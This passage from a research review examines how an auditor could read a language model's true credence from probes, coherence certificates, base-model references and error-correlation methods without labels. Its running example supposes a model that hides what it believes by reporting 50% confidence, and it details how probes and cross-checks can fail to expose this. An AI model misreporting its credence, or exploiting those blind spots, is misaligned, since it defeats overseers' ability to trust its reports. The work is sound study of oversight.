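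Researchers can verify a wider range of beliefs by looking at what a model does instead of what it says. For example, a model that denies knowing the user's gender but refers to the user with the feminine French "allée" rather than the masculine "allé" has acted on a belief that the user is a woman. Smith and colleagues consider beliefs that affect actions in this way a promising direction for research, but warn that role-play can explain a model's actions as well as its statements.

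### Reading back a 70% credence

Each belief in these model organisms is either present or absent, but an auditor has to tell a credence of 95% from one of 50%. Testing whether a probe can do this would require a model with a known intermediate credence. Several published experiments have done parts of such a test, but none seems to have given a model an intermediate credence, trained it to report a different one, and then tried to recover the original with a label-free probe.

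The closest to such a test is the coin task in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of single flips of four imaginary coins, two fair and two biased. The biased coins favoured one side 70% of the time in half of the runs and 80% in the other half. No training example stated a probability. The researchers then asked the models about the coins, including whether a given bias was 70% or 80%. All the models preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The difference was large enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly.

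The models learned probabilities more extreme than the frequencies they were shown. They gave the favoured side of the 70% coin a probability of about 82%, and that of the 80% coin about 97%. This is odd, because exaggeration should have raised their loss during training, as it does for a probe trained with labels. The researchers do not know the cause, but suggest that earlier training on human ratings or an undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service may be responsible. An investigator who labelled the models' belief about the first coin "70%" would mark down a probe for correctly reading 82%.

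Stating the frequency in the prompt is not a safe alternative. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models read that a coin lands heads a certain percentage of the time and then predicted a flip. Across the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models came no closer to the stated percentages than smaller ones did.

Graded probabilities can still be read from a model's activations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six models long strings of letters generated by hidden Markov models. These are random processes that move between hidden states and emit letters with probabilities that depend on the state. Someone who knows the rules of the process can use the letters so far to calculate how likely each state is. For example, suppose states A and B are equally likely, and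 A emits an F 70% of the time and B 30%. One F then raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.7. If the state stays the same, a second F raises it to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

Balcells and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these probabilities from the activations. At the best layer, the probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the probabilities on letters they had not seen. The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that the probes had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the replacement encoded the appropriate probabilities, but much worse when it encoded unrelated ones, so the models were using this information. In most cases the activations supported better predictions than the models' final output did.

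Those probes had the exact probabilities as labels, and the models had no incentive to misreport. The same kind of signal was weaker in ordinary-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) trained a small model on prose that drifted among eight hidden states. A probe trained with labels explained at most 49% of the variation in the ideal probabilities.

A probe may also recover a probability that the model does not use. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes models trained to infer a user's preferences about flights. Probes could recover the models' changing beliefs about these preferences, but the probes' accuracy was unrelated to how well the models' choices matched the ideal ones. The researchers could not tell whether the models used the beliefs.

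A proper test of graded credence could adapt the coin task to something closer to the auditor's question. An investigator might invent a dozen software suppliers and train a model on individual reports of whether their programs contained security holes, with frequencies ranging from 5% to 95% and several at 50%. Because of the overshooting, the training frequencies could not serve as the answers, so the investigator would have to measure what the model had learned, for instance by offering it tickets that pay $1 if a program has a hole. A model with a credence of 0.82 should buy a ticket at 80 cents and refuse one at 85 cents.

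When a model has no reason to hedge, asking it how confident it is may work nearly as well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many different responses and finds that, in the best models, a single stated probability provides over 90% of the predictive power of the full set. In weak models, the stated probability is a much poorer summary of the responses.

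The investigator would next train the model to answer "about 50%" when users ask about certain suppliers, then repeat the bets. If the prices it accepts have moved toward 50 cents, the training has changed the model's credence as well as its report, and it is no longer hedging. If the prices haven't moved, the model is hedging and its credence is known. The suppliers to which it actually assigns 50% then provide cases of honest uncertainty for comparison.

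The label-free probe should learn from other questions, without access to the frequencies or the bets. Its score should be the average absolute difference between its output and the credence shown by the bets, because AUROC measures only ranking. CCS would probably do badly, because its loss penalizes intermediate outputs. The investigator could instead use the distance between the two halves of each contrast pair, but converting those distances into percentages would require already knowing the model's credences about some suppliers.

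## Checking one unlabelled signal against another

An auditor who has no test model with a verified belief can still compare the available signals, such as the audited model's stated confidence, a probe's output and the variation among repeated answers. Disagreement between these signals can show that at least one is wrong. Identifying which one requires an assumption about at least one of them, and checking that assumption usually requires labels.

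### Why a disagreement doesn't settle itself

Suppose the model reports 50% confidence that the program has a security hole, and a CCS probe outputs 95%. At most one of these numbers is the model's credence. If its credence is 95%, the model is hedging. If its credence is 50%, the model's report is honest, and the probe has either picked up some other feature or overstated the model's confidence. Both explanations are consistent with the same disagreement, so the disagreement gives the auditor no reason to prefer either.

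Past performance doesn't help much. The auditor already doubts the model's stated confidence. Even if the probe was accurate on ordinary benchmarks, that doesn't show whether it follows truth, popular opinion or the model's own belief. A low loss doesn't show this either, by Theorem 1.

The auditor might therefore look for another signal. Suppose they make the model answer "yes" or "no" twenty times, and it answers "yes" nineteen times, which matches the probe's 95%. The model might still lean toward "yes" on every question of this form, or repeat what a typical commentator would say about such a program. To rule that out, the auditor would need either known credences or another signal, which would be open to the same doubt.

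Agreement still has some value. If three signals each err on 20% of questions for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong on only 0.8%, but if they err for the same reason, that figure rises to 20%. An auditor who sees three matching signals needs to know which case applies and can't tell from the match alone.

### Two probes with the same errors

CCS and the principal-component method look like good checks on each other, because CCS uses the logic of truth and falsehood and the principal-component method ignores it. Farquhar and colleagues compared their answers to the same questions. If two methods have accuracies a and b and their errors are independent, they should agree on a share of yes-or-no questions equal to

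ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent. In every case Farquhar and colleagues examined, CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than this formula predicts from their accuracies.

Some of the extra agreement may arise because some questions are easier than others. Suppose both methods are always right on an easy half of the questions and independently right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each is 80% accurate overall, but they agree on 76% of questions instead of the 68% expected if their errors were independent across all questions. Farquhar and colleagues favour another explanation, that the consistency condition in CCS does little and both methods find much the same thing in the contrast pairs. The variance formula that Emmons credits to Belrose gives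 a reason to expect this.

Under either explanation, an auditor who runs both probes gets less than two independent pieces of evidence. When Alice's opinion appeared in the prompt, CCS, the principal-component method and k-means all tracked it, so an auditor who took a majority vote would have been confidently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that the results may predict how future methods behave, because two methods with such different motivations behave so similarly.

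### What incoherence can refute

Logic can sometimes show that a signal is wrong without help from another signal. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, shows that a model's answers to logically related questions can prove, without labels, that it is miscalibrated. A single question isn't enough, because whatever probabilities the model states, the outcomes might occur at exactly those rates.

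Suppose a model assesses many programs and, on average, gives 80% to "This program has a security hole" and 80% to "This program has no security hole". The shares of programs with and without holes must add up to 100%, but the model's averages add up to 160%. However many programs have holes, the two averages are off by at least 60 percentage points in total, or 30 points each on average. Kato calls such a lower bound on error a certificate.

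The certificate doesn't identify the faulty answer. If 80% of the programs have holes, the first answer is right on average and the second is 60 points too high. If only 20% have holes, it is the other way round. Kato proves that no certificate for a group of questions can identify a particular answer as faulty without assumptions about the other answers.

Averages can also hide errors. One of Kato's examples has four equally common cases, with the following answers to a question and its negation. The profit columns assume a bettor who treats each answer as the dollar price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.

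| Case | "Has a hole" | "Has no hole" | Sum | Guaranteed profit, each bet based on one price | Guaranteed profit, bets based on both prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The average answers add up to 1, so the test on averages finds no inconsistency. But exactly one of the two tickets pays out $1 in each case, so the bettor can make 25 cents in case 3 by buying both for 75 cents, and 25 cents in case 4 by selling both for $1.25.

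These profits measure miscalibration. If the answers were calibrated, tickets priced at 75 cents would pay out 75% of the time, so a bettor who looked only at a ticket's own price would break even on average. Cases 1 and 2 give such a bettor no guaranteed profit. "Has no hole" costs 50 cents in both, so a bet that gains in one case could lose as much in the other. Over all four cases the guaranteed profit averages 12.5 cents on two tickets, or 6.25 cents per ticket, so the answers are miscalibrated by at least 1/16 on average.

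No larger bound is possible. Suppose the program has a hole only in cases 2 and 4. Every answer to "has a hole" is then correct, and the two answers of 0.50 are right half the time, as they should be. Only the answers of 0.75 and 0.25 are wrong, each by 0.25. They make up a quarter of the answers, so the average error is exactly 1/16.

A bettor who can see both prices before betting makes an average of 37.5 cents on the two tickets, which gives a bound of 3/16. This bound applies to a stricter kind of calibration, in which each answer must match the frequency among cases with the same *pair* of answers. It is also the average distance of the answers from coherence, so an auditor might well report it as the degree of miscalibration. Kato warns that this would be three times the amount of ordinary miscalibration that can be proved from the answers. Taken alone, cases 1 and 2 have incoherent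 answers every time, yet each answer can be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense.

#### Coherent answers can be badly wrong

A model's answers can be coherent and still badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 95% to "has a hole" and 5% to "has no hole" for every program, when only 10% of them have holes. Both answers are 85 points off, but they add up to 100%, so no bettor can be sure of a profit and the certificate is zero. Kato stresses that a certificate of zero means only that the model is "not refuted", and never that it is "calibrated".

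The auditor faces this problem in the hedging case. The model's stated 50% for a hole and 50% for no hole are coherent, and so are the probe's 95% and 5%. Checking coherence therefore doesn't help the auditor decide between the two signals.

Incoherent outputs from the probe would not show that it had misread the model either, because the model's own credences may be incoherent.

CCS discards this kind of evidence when it averages its two estimates of "yes". Raw outputs of 0.8 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" become 0.75 and 0.25, the nearest pair that adds up to 1. This averaging never increases the total squared error. In this example, the error falls from 0.13 to 0.125 if the answer is "yes" and from 1.13 to 1.125 if it is "no". But because the averaged outputs always add up to 1, this kind of check can never show that they are wrong. Kato shows that such a repair can increase the calibration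 error while removing every sign of it. An auditor should therefore run the test on the raw outputs.

#### The test on real predictors

When probabilities are exact, a tiny difference between them can change the bound sharply. Suppose the two 0.50s in cases 1 and 2 become 0.499 and 0.501. The bettor can then tell the cases apart by that price alone, and the bound for those two cases jumps from zero to just over 1/4. Rounding to two decimals returns it to zero. Kato avoids the jump by allowing only bets that change gradually with the price. This lowers the bound but never turns a positive one into zero.

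Kato then tested four systems that assign probabilities to topics. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, Eikos-4B is an open model of the same kind, Qwen3.5-4B is the model from which Eikos was built, and DeBERTa-v3-large is a classifier used without training on the task. For each news item, the test asked which of four topics it belonged to, and then, for each topic separately, whether the item had that topic and whether it did not. A second dataset, DBpedia, had 14 topics. Kato fixed the analysis in advance and used no labels to compute these certificates:

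| System | News topics | DBpedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.029 | – |
| Eikos-4B | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.070 | 0.032 |

Jev did not meet the criterion for a full test on DBpedia. All seven certificates in the table are positive, so none of these systems was calibrated on the questions tested. The 0.194 means Qwen's answers were off by at least 19 percentage points on average. Kato later used labels to estimate the errors, and the certificates were between about half and nine tenths of those estimates. A simpler test that compared only average answers did about as well, and gave a slightly higher bound in five of the seven cases.

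An auditor could apply the same test to a probe with little effort, by asking about many programs in both forms and adding the two averages. The auditor would have to be sure that the two forms are opposites. "This program is safe" is not the negation of "This program has a security hole", because a program can be dangerous in other ways. In one of Kato's simulations, a perfectly calibrated predictor received a positive certificate because the test had left out one of the possible labels.

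### Correcting one signal with another

The model's stated confidence and the probe's output can also be treated as two predictions of the same outcomes. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, call two predictors mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. If no such pattern exists, at least one predictor is miscalibrated, and detecting this requires no labels.

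Mutual calibration does not rule out hedging. Suppose a model gives every program a 50% chance of having a hole, while a probe gives half of them 95% and the rest 5%. If 95% of the first group and 5% of the second have holes, then half of all the programs do, and both signals are calibrated. The model could still be hedging on every program, because a constant 50% is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of questions even though it is uninformative.

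Kong and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion when one predictor is known to be calibrated. In their example, two predictors forecast whether an investment will double in value. The one to be improved gives a probability of 10% for half of the cases (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B), averaging 40%. The reference always gives 50%. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments double, so the other predictor is 10 percentage points too low on average.

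The correction moves the forecasts as little as possible, in terms of squared distance, until they average 50%. This means adding 10 points to each, which gives 20% and 80%. The table compares the average squared gap between forecast and frequency before and after, for two of the many possibilities that are consistent with a true average of 50%:

| True frequency in group A | True frequency in group B | Squared gap before | Squared gap after |
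|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The gain is 0.01 in both rows and for every other pair of frequencies that averages 50%. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement of this kind exists exactly when the two predictors are not mutually calibrated. The guarantee applies to squared error or a similar measure that rewards honest probabilities. The average distance from the true frequencies doesn't have to shrink, and in the second row it stays at 30 points.

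#### Trust in place of labels

The forecasts don't show that the 50% is the one to trust. If an investor knew instead that the predictor with 10% and 70% was calibrated, the true average would be 40%, and the investor would need to lower the constant 50% by 10 points rather than raise the other predictor's forecasts. An investor who trusted neither could conclude only that the errors in their average forecasts add up to at least 10 points.

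The assumption also has to be roughly right. If the true average is below 45%, raising the forecasts to an average of 50% increases the squared error, because the original average of 40% was closer. Kong and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the guaranteed gain shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows, but measuring that error requires labels.

An auditor's conclusion depends on which signal they use as the reference. Suppose the model's stated confidence is 50% for every program and the probe's outputs average 70%. An auditor who trusts the stated confidence will lower the probe's outputs until they average 50%, while one who trusts the probe will conclude that the stated confidence is too low on average.

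#### The base model as the reference

Kong and colleagues used the base version of a language model as the reference. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, which tends to make it more accurate but overconfident. The researchers tested three pairs of models with 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The table below gives the calibration error for two of the benchmarks, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows results for temperature scaling, which fits a single rescaling factor to labelled answers.

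| Model | Benchmark | Base model | Trained model | Trained model, corrected without labels | Trained model, rescaled with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MMLU-Redux | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 | CommonsenseQA | 6.1 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | MMLU-Redux | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 3.6 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| Ministral 3 | MMLU-Redux | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
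| Ministral 3 | CommonsenseQA | 13.5 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

The correction reduced the error by more than 40% in every row, and in half of them it outperformed rescaling with labels. It was weakest for LLaMA, whose base model gave low confidence unusually often and so provided less information. The improvement was much smaller when Kong and colleagues replaced the base model with a dummy that assigned every option the same probability, so the information came largely from the base model.

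Researchers found that base models are often better calibrated than post-trained models by comparing the two on labelled benchmarks. Kong and colleagues suggest that users without this knowledge collect a small labelled set to choose the reference, although the correction itself never uses those labels. On questions that nobody can answer, users have to assume that the base model is still better calibrated.

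*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from multiple-choice questions to free answers. One version gives the trained model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. Another learns a linear map from the trained model's last-layer activations to the base model's on the same text, then passes the result through the base model's output layer. This second version is close to a label-free probe, except that it is trained to match another model's activations rather than to find coherence.

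The version that runs the base model reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best earlier label-free methods, and the version that reads activations reduced it by 35.3%. The results varied a good deal with the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, running the base model cut the error from 17 points to 3 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but only from 53 to 30 on SQuAD, where rescaling with labels cut it to 9. Tan and colleagues do not establish why base models are better calibrated, so there is no theory to predict where the reference will be good.

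An earlier method of this kind worked poorly when the two models chose different answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the base model's confidence then applies to its own answer, not the trained model's. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the trained model 60%. Matching the trained model's confidence to that of a perfectly calibrated base model would make the trained model underconfident by 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points overall. Luo and colleagues therefore fit their correction only to questions on which the models agree. That works well for calibration, but an auditor may care most about the questions where further training has changed the answer.

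The assumption has already failed for one newer kind of model. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, applied it to five Qwen3 models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The base models' confidence in these answers had an average AUROC between 0.34 and 0.51, depending on the model and on whether the score included the reasoning. In most of these settings, wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones, which the researchers needed labels to discover. They suggest that long reasoning is too unfamiliar to a base model for its probabilities to reflect correctness.

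Their own method replaces the base model with repeated answers. It trains a confidence score on whether two answers to the same question agree, and they prove that with enough questions the score becomes calibrated to self-consistency, the chance that another answer would match. If C is the score, S the self-consistency and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

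where E[Z | C] is the average of Z among answers with the score C. The left side is the calibration error at that score. Unlabelled data can make the first term on the right small. The second is the gap between self-consistency and correctness, and measuring it takes labels. Over 36 combinations of model and dataset, one version of the method lowered the average calibration error from 19.7 points, for the models' token probabilities, to 8.3. The gap was evidently modest on those benchmarks, but a model that consistently repeats a misconception would make it large.

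Even with a perfectly calibrated reference, the auditor could not tell whether the model is hedging. The reference reflects how often programs have holes, but the auditor wants to know what the model believes about one program. If the base model gives a 50% chance of a hole, the trained model may still have learned to spot the hole and be hiding it. The averaged token probabilities don't help either, because they measure how likely the words "I'm about 50% sure" are rather than how likely the hole is.

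### Accuracy from three signals

Statisticians can estimate how accurate several signals are without trusting any one of them, if they make an assumption about how the signals' errors are related. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of clinicians who disagreed, without knowing the right answers. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2014), in *Ranking and Combining Multiple Predictors without Labeled Data*, did something similar for classifiers, using the correlations between their predictions.

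Suppose an auditor has yes-or-no answers from a CCS probe, a principal-component probe and the model itself. Count "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. If both answers are equally common, the correlation between two signals is the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Now assume that each signal is equally likely to err on true and false claims, and that its errors are independent of the others' errors. If a signal has accuracy a, let r = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The correlation between signals i and j is then

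c_ij = r_i × r_j

Suppose the correlation is 0.48 between the two probes, 0.40 between CCS and the model's answers, and 0.30 between the principal-component probe and the model's answers. The first figure alone would leave the accuracies open. Both probes might be right about 85% of the time, or one might be perfect and the other right 74% of the time. With all three correlations, the unknown values for the other two signals cancel out:

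r_CCS² = (0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

So r is 0.8 for the CCS probe, which means an accuracy of 90%. For the principal-component probe, r is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, an accuracy of 80%, and for the model's answers, r is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, an accuracy of 75%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same correlations, so the auditor also has to assume that the signals are more accurate than chance.

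#### When two signals share errors

CCS and the principal-component method agree too often, which makes it doubtful that their errors are independent in this example. If the true accuracies are still 90%, 80% and 75%, but shared errors raise the correlation between the two probes from 0.48 to 0.70, the auditor's calculation gives 98% for CCS, 86% for the principal-component probe and 71% for the model's answers. The calculation counts the probes' shared errors as evidence of their accuracy and underestimates the accuracy of the model's answers, which don't share those errors. This is a serious bias for an auditor choosing between a probe and a model's report.

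A fourth signal can expose the problem. If all the errors are independent, the correlations must satisfy

c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

Suppose the fourth signal has an accuracy of 70%, so that r is 0.4. Its correlations with the CCS probe, the principal-component probe and the model's answers should be 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20. All three products are 0.096 if the correlation between the two probes is 0.48, but the first product rises to 0.14 if that correlation is 0.70. The auditor would learn from this mismatch, without labels, that the assumption is wrong for at least some of the signals.

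#### When all of them share a bias

The test fails if all three signals track the same wrong feature, such as popular opinion instead of truth. Suppose the CCS probe matches popular opinion on 90% of questions, the principal-component probe on 80% and the model's answers on 75%, and their mismatches are independent. The correlations are again 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so the method again returns 90%, 80% and 75%, but these are now rates of agreement with popular opinion rather than accuracies.

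How accurate the signals really are depends on how often popular opinion is right, which doesn't affect the correlations. If the departures from popular opinion have nothing to do with the truth, the accuracies are:

| Signal | Estimate from correlations | Accuracy if opinion is right on 60% of questions | Accuracy if opinion is right on 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS probe | 90% | 58% | 34% |
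| Principal-component probe | 80% | 56% | 38% |
| Model's answers | 75% | 55% | 40% |

The order is reversed in the last column. The method ranks the CCS probe first, but the probe is the worst of the three on questions about popular misconceptions because it follows popular opinion most closely. Adding a fourth signal that followed popular opinion in the same way would not reveal this problem, because that signal would satisfy the equality above.

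The method recovers whatever hidden yes-or-no variable makes the signals' remaining errors independent. That variable could be the truth, the model's belief or what most people think, and the correlations don't show which. An auditor who suspects the model of hedging needs it to be the model's belief. Even then, a yes-or-no variable would show only which answer the model favours, not whether its credence is 95% or 55%.

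The auditor's best option is to combine signals that are likely to fail for different reasons. Training that rewards modest-sounding answers could distort a model's stated confidence without affecting a probe. The probe could instead pick up a prominent but irrelevant feature that has no effect on which bets the model accepts. A model with something to gain from seeming unsure might distort both its statements and its bets, leaving the probe as the only one of the three signals outside its control. An auditor could measure how often the signals fail together on model organisms with verified beliefs, but would have to assume the same rate for beliefs nobody has verified.
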